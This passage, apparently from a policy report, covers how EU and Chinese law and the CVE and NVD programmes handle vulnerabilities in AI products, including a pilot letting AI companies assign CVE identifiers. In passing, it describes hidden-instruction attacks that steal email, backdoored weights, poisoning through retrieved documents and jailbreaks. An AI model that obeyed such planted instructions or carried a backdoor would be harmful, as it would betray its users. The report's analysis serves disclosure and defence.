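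ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the legal definitions, and they do not mention AI. A vulnerability is a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. It is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Nothing in this limits the duty to faults in code or to flaws with a CVE number, so some model flaws should count. Several cases show where the limits probably lie:

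- A company sells an email assistant as an app, and criminals use hidden instructions to steal customers' mail. The company probably has to report this even if the model runs on its own servers, because the law covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work.
- Researchers find the same flaw and nobody else uses it. The company has no duty to report it. EchoLeak would have been in this position, since CISA recorded no exploitation.
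- Somebody jailbreaks an open model on their own computer. The owner of the system has given permission, so the flaw is not "actively exploited" however dangerous the answer is.
- An intruder replaces the weights in a commercial product with a backdoored version. This may be a severe incident, which the manufacturer must report even if nobody has yet used the backdoor.

A chatbot that people use only through a website is probably not a product under this law. Weights sold separately might not be either, because the law defines software as computer code, and it is unclear whether a file of numbers counts as code. The same question made Ledger-7B hard to classify.

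The Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance in July 2026, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026). The reporting duty also covers products already on the market, so it affects makers of older AI products.

An early warning does not need to include a CVE number or its European equivalent, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. After a fix or mitigation becomes available, ENISA must add a publicly known vulnerability to the European Vulnerability Database, in agreement with the manufacturer. An exploited AI flaw that no CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) had accepted could therefore be listed in a public database. Reports go to national response teams, and the European Commission notes that a team may delay passing one on for justified security reasons.

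Most of the law's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. One of them, the duty to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, could cause more trouble for AI than the reporting rule. It is widely known in the industry that language models can mistake hostile text for instructions. If that general knowledge makes the flaw a "known" vulnerability, almost no AI assistant could comply, but if it doesn't, the rule misses the flaw that OWASP ranks first for language models. The law's definition of "exploitable" probably offers a way out, because it refers to practical operating conditions. A manufacturer could argue that its assistant has too little access for an attacker to gain anything. This reading would reward limiting an assistant's access, which is the most dependable defence, but regulators have yet to confirm it.

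### China's rules

Since 1 September 2021, China has required makers of software and hardware to report any vulnerability they learn of in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, even if nobody has exploited it. The EU's deadline is shorter but covers far fewer flaws. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, reportedly because the company had told the developers of the widely used program Log4j about a serious flaw without promptly telling the ministry.

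The rules also generally bar people who find flaws from publishing details before the maker has a fix, and bar them from giving unpublished information to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. Western researchers have argued that early reports could help Chinese intelligence services, which would learn of flaws before most users could fix them.

A vulnerability report must give the product's name, model and version, which suits AI programs that customers install better than hosted chatbots. Operators of online services must repair flaws but do not have the same two-day reporting duty. The rules do not specify whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability.

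Many of the requirements in China's main standard for generative AI concern the content a model may generate. The standard took effect in November 2025 and builds on the basic security requirements for generative AI services that the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. The 2024 version lists 31 risks, including discrimination, the violation of other people's rights and content that threatens state power. It also requires a service to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, drawn from a bank of at least 500, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

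ETSI's standard and the CVE rules lack numbers like these. A Chinese regulator can use them to say that a model failed, whereas a CNA has to decide for itself when refusal training is "fundamentally ineffective". But a model could answer 25 out of 500 prohibited questions and still pass. A test with plainly worded questions also shows little about how a model would handle an attacker who rewords one question hundreds of times. Other governments could adopt the measurement method but probably not the list of prohibited subjects, which includes political speech that would be legal in most European countries.

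### Terms, prices and national aims

Anyone following several of these documents has to translate between them. ETSI defines data poisoning as putting malicious data into a training dataset, but the European draft also includes data that a model retrieves while it is working. Suppose an attacker adds a document with hidden instructions to a company's files, and an AI assistant later reads it. This is not data poisoning under ETSI's definition, but it seems to be both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection under the European draft. A CNA might label it CWE-1427 or CWE-349.

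These documents define even basic terms differently. The European draft takes one definition of "risk" from the AI Act, based on harm, and another from the Cyber Resilience Act, based on loss or disruption, and notes that other EU laws have their own. "Control" means almost any safeguard in SP 800-53, but only a measure that limits an attack's consequences in the European draft. In October 2026 NIST renamed its overlay project because an executive order had directed US agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". SP 800-53 already uses "SI" for a family of controls, System and Information Integrity, which includes the control on correcting flaws.

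Price is another obstacle. DIN sold ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2025), the enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 27090, from 74.40 euros, and ISO/IEC's 2026 final draft from 233.60 euros. It charged at least 149.80 euros for the draft AI Act standard. These sums are small for a large company, but they matter to a student adapting open models or a researcher comparing six standards to check which attacks are missing. Standards bodies rely on sales for part of their income, but ETSI and NIST give their documents away, so the work can be funded in other ways. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about toy safety, that the public has an overriding interest in seeing standards that form part of EU law.

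Governments also want different things from the rules. The AI Act is meant to protect people's safety and rights, while China's content standard is also meant to protect the state. US frameworks are mostly voluntary for private companies, and the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's AI framework. Technical committees can usually avoid these differences by covering only attacks that everyone wants to stop, such as poisoning and model theft. They will find it much harder to agree on jailbreaks, because what a model should refuse is partly a political question.

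The differences also affect whom a researcher may warn about a flaw. FLARE-AI's approach is to send one report to every developer a flaw might affect. A researcher in China who finds an input that exploits several foreign models can tell each model's maker about its own product, but sending the unpublished details to a shared database abroad, or to companies that build on those models, could break Chinese law.

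## Can the vulnerability programmes take on more work?

Standards and laws mostly rely on the CVE Program to name individual flaws and on the NVD to describe them. Adding AI-specific flaws would give more work to two programmes that have recently struggled with money, staff and decision-making.

### The contract scare and its aftermath

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE Board that its contract to run the CVE and CWE lists would end the next day. CPO Magazine (2025) reported that existing records would have stayed on GitHub but new entries would have stopped. Scanners would then have missed more new flaws every week.

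CISA extended the contract that night. Meanwhile, some Board members had prepared an alternative, the CVE Foundation, a non-profit that could collect and manage CVE records, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025). They argued that a system the whole world uses should not depend on one government. CISA later argued that private owners would have conflicts of interest and would put shareholders ahead of national security. This is a fair objection to ownership by a company, but it is weaker against a non-profit. The present Board also has similar conflicts, because many of its members work for companies whose products have flaws that the programme catalogues.

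CISA kept control and is still the only sponsor. In September 2025 it said it was considering ways to diversify the funding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* (2025). In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads the CISA branch responsible for the programme, said that contracts and funding were secure and that funding had "never been an issue". She declined to give details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Her second claim is hard to reconcile with what happened in April 2025, unless she meant that the money existed and only the contract was late.

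Not everyone on the Board can check this. When a member asked again in January 2026 to see MITRE's contract with CISA, MITRE's staff said they could not provide it, according to the CVE Program's minutes. CISA's representatives on the Board presumably know the terms, but other members may have to rely on what the agency tells them. The CVE Program's attendance list for 2 September has 24 names, including three from CISA, and lists nobody as working for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Cerkovnik has said that AI companies should be better represented in the programme.

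Congress may settle part of this. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a plan to write CISA's role into the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning against rules that could limit the programme's ability to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law could make the programme harder to abandon, but if it also fixed what counts as a vulnerability, adding a new kind of flaw, such as one specific to AI, might require another law instead of a vote of the Board.

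### More than one numbering system

The scare also drew attention to other lists. ENISA opened the European Vulnerability Database (EUVD) a few weeks later, in May 2025, but a 2022 EU law, the NIS2 Directive, already required it. The database gives flaws European numbers but is built around CVE identifiers, so software can match most entries automatically. GCVE, a project of Luxembourg's response team CIRCL, lets each approved organisation issue numbers under its own prefix without asking a central body. It treats existing CVE numbers as one branch of its scheme.

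The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* instead proposes a shared global catalogue with more inclusive governance, funded by other countries as well as the United States. This would reduce dependence on one funder, but governments would have to agree on who decides disputed cases.

At two security conferences in August 2026, officials and company representatives played down the risk of rival systems. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) quotes Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA as saying he does not see the EUVD as duplicating effort at all. Lisa Olson of Microsoft, who sits on the CVE Board, was less sure and thought the programme had to "rise to the moment" to keep a competitor from replacing it.

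The optimists are probably right about ordinary software, since the newer lists reuse CVE numbers. The risk is greater for AI-specific flaws, which often have no CVE number to reuse. If CNAs keep refusing to assign numbers to jailbreaks, one GCVE organisation might number each successful wording and another might number each affected model. Security companies would then have to compare descriptions by hand to find out whether two entries described the same flaw, as they did in 1999.

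### More records than the forecasts

The CVE Program published 48,171 records in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 kept rising during the year, and the 2026 total appears to have exceeded all of them.

| Date in 2026 | Records so far that year | Forecast for the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| February | | 50,000 (FIRST) |
| Mid-April | 18,247 | 70,135 (Jerry Gamblin) |
| 18 September | More than 67,000 | About 96,000 (CVEForecast.org) |
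| Mid-November | More than 100,000 | |

The figures up to April come from Infosecurity Magazine, those for September from SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) and the November total from Abdullahi. They imply about 310 new records a day between April and September and about 570 a day after that, compared with 132 a day in 2025. Records are clearly being added faster than in 2025, but the November total needs some caution because either the pace nearly doubled in the autumn or the last two counts include different things.

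Part of the growth comes from more organisations being able to assign numbers. The programme had just over 460 CNAs in September 2025 (CISA, 2025) and more than 530 by August 2026. Another part comes from AI tools that search code for flaws. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 high and critical flaws from notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model in April.

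Many more flaws never reach the list. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos to check important software, and they found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That is nearly twice the total number of CVE records published by mid-September. Anthropic reported the figure from a survey of its partners. Some of the flaws were probably in private or unreleased code, which needs no public record, but others may not have been fixed or written up yet.

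### What the NVD no longer does

NIST explained in April 2026 why it had stopped trying to enrich every record. Submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that had built up since early 2024. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Enriching as many records as in 2025 would cover about 40 per cent of those published from January to mid-November 2026.

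NIST now prioritises three groups of flaws: those in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in "critical software" as defined under a 2021 executive order. It lists the rest as "Lowest Priority" and enriches them only if somebody asks by email and it has the resources. It also moved backlogged records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" group, and it no longer routinely adds its own score when the CNA has supplied one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* reports that NIST asked the public in August for ideas on modernising the database, so these rules may change again.

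AI software might seem to fall mostly outside the priority groups. NIST's list of critical software covers operating systems, web browsers, network controls and similar products, and it has no category for AI. But the other two groups don't depend on the type of product, so the answer varies:

- MONAI Label qualified as soon as CISA listed its flaw as exploited, although few people outside medical imaging have heard of it.
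- Microsoft 365 Copilot should qualify if federal agencies use it.
- BentoML would qualify if an agency runs it, which outsiders may not know.
- MoviePilot, which manages media libraries at home, almost certainly would not.

The claim is therefore probably true of small open-source AI tools and false of the assistants that large organisations buy. Nobody seems to have published a count, so we can't say which group has more records. A new AI tool can also spread to thousands of companies before any agency adopts it, and until one does, defenders may have only the CNA's own label, score and product names.

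In September 2026, CISA published a plan to improve the CVE program's records. It covers governance, participation, infrastructure and the content of records, but sets no targets or deadlines (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP group on product identifiers, told Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, that he supported everything in the plan, but that none of it would fix what he considers the main problem, the growing share of records without a machine-readable product identifier. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck added that many of the proposed indicators could be measured today but aren't shared publicly. AI models are harder to identify than ordinary packages, so the lack of identifiers, if it continues, would probably affect them more than most products.

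### Is this a crisis?

On 30 July 2026, the CVE Program held an online forum about AI tools that find flaws, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. In his talk, "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Gamblin argued that CVE exists to name flaws, that a longer list partly means people are getting better at finding them, and that only a small fraction of records ever requires urgent action. Robert Hansen of the company Rude Evidence said that the number of disclosed flaws is growing much faster than the number that attackers use.

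Some teams that receive the reports, however, said the volume had risen tenfold or more, and many complained of duplicates, false positives and bugs with no security impact. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation said the burden was especially heavy for open-source projects with little money or staff. Many participants mentioned burnout.

The reports have improved since the spring but are not much easier to check. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub told one of the August conferences that the first four months of 2026 were full of "AI slop" and that most reports since had been valid. However, a wrong report can now look as convincing as a right one, and she said it may be easier to fix a doubtful flaw than to disprove it. GitHub had published more than 7,000 identifiers by then, which she believed was an annual record for any CNA. Cerkovnik's team at CISA was handling 360 to 400 cases at a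 time.

Both sides can be right. Gamblin and Hansen are talking about how much danger defenders face, which the number of records measures poorly, while the maintainers and CNAs are talking about their own workload, which grows with every report, including the worthless ones. The forum's poll is weak evidence for the size of the problem, since participants chose to attend and the organisers called it a beta test, but its results are consistent with what CISA, GitHub and NIST have each said about their own queues. Katie Noble, a Board member who works for Intel, went furthest and said she did not think the programme was "capable of keeping up at this point".

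AI also takes over some of the work. Participants said it helped them reproduce flaws, draft records and write advisories. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said about 80 per cent of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes, although people still reviewed them. AI is less reliable at classifying flaws. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University found that language models were better at noticing vulnerable code than at choosing its exact CWE entry, and that they might pick the right family of entries but the wrong entry within it. Classifying a prompt injection flaw involves a similar choice, between command injection and its child entry for prompt injection.

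### Letting AI companies assign identifiers

By early August 2026 the CVE Program had given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary permission, under a pilot, to assign identifiers to flaws that their models find in certain software other than their own. OpenAI's ordinary permission as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) covers only its own products. Under the pilot, a company that can find thousands of flaws also has to do much of the work of recording them, without flooding the CVE list.

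The CVE Program therefore added conditions to its normal rules. A person must validate each flaw, and the company must supply reproducible evidence, a CWE label, a link to the product's code or download page, and a proposed fix where feasible. The company should not assign a CVE number to a flaw that matters only in unsupported installations or ones with no real security relevance. The programme also encourages an SSVC analysis to help readers decide what to do first.

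Other conditions concern who gets to assign the number:

1. If the product's maker is a CNA, the AI company may not assign an identifier at all.
2. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the company must work with that one unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
3. Otherwise, the company must tell the maker that it can choose any CNA, and may publish its own record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

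Three days is a short time for a volunteer who maintains a project at weekends. The company must also notify the maker before disclosing a flaw and avoid exposing users to attack unnecessarily, so it should not publish after 72 hours merely because the third condition allows it. The outcome depends largely on how companies balance these two duties.

The pilot is to last six months and end with a formal review, after which the programme may extend, change or stop it. No results appear to be public yet. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the Board discussed in August how the community saw the pilot's purpose and terminology, and asked for a small group to look at scope, duplicates and who gets credit for a discovery. Such disputes are to be expected when several AI systems search the same code.

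The human check applies to identifiers, and a company can send out other reports without one. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic scanner that sends open-source projects reports written by its model, without human review. Only projects that opt in get them, so the arrangement suits maintainers who prefer early warnings to polished ones. It still moves the work of checking from the company that runs the model to the people who fix the code.

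The pilot changes little for flaws in AI models themselves. Anthropic could not assign a CVE ID to a flaw in ChatGPT, because OpenAI is a CNA. It might assign one to a prompt injection flaw in an open-source agent whose maintainer is not a CNA, but the maintainer could have only three days to check a result that varies between attempts.

### What AI-specific records would cost

The work each record takes is a bigger problem than the number of records, and it differs a great deal between types of flaw. Maugeri found about 670 records of attacks on AI itself in roughly five years. If ten times that many arrived in one year, they would add less than 7 per cent to the 2026 total.

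| New type of record | Checking the report | Likely disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered weights | Quick for the original file, since anyone can compare hashes | Which adapted copies are affected, and who should number them |
| Prompt injection in a named product | Repeated attempts in the same configuration | Whether the attack only got past an imperfect filter, and which CWE entry fits |
| Jailbreak of a model | Many attempts for each wording and version | Whether it is a vulnerability at all, and whether a new wording is a new one |

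Suppose CNAs agreed to consider jailbreaks and received 1,000 reports a year. If each report took one working day to reproduce, compare with earlier reports and decide on, the work would occupy four or five analysts full time. The one-day figure is a guess, but employing that many analysts would be a small expense for a big AI developer and a large one for an open-source foundation.

Disputes would add to the workload. In a case that the Board discussed in January 2026, a CNA did not regard a reported issue as a vulnerability, so the researcher turned to a second CNA, which took the matter to MITRE. MITRE set up an email exchange between the two CNAs, the researcher and the project's maintainer also became involved, and the second CNA eventually published the record. Board members agreed that such email threads are inefficient and hard to scale. They also clarified that the 72 hours CNAs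 have for assigning an identifier begin only once somebody has decided that a vulnerability exists. Deciding whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability is the hard part, so a developer could take weeks over it without missing a deadline.

In September the Board decided to prepare a vote on turning "one vulnerability per identifier" from a recommendation into a requirement, with penalties for CNAs that don't comply, up to removal from the programme. The change would help people who now have to untangle records that describe several flaws. But a CNA that receives a report of five wordings that all get past the same filter can't easily tell whether it has one vulnerability or five, and it may prefer to refuse the report.

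CNAs pay for their own work, so a developer that assigns CVE IDs to flaws in its own model bears most of the cost. The public pays when no CNA clearly covers the product, because the case then goes to a CNA of last resort, such as CISA. Daniel Larson of CISA told the July forum that these CNAs already have growing queues, partly because AI tools keep finding flaws in abandoned projects. Flaws in adapted models that their publishers no longer maintain would join the same queues.
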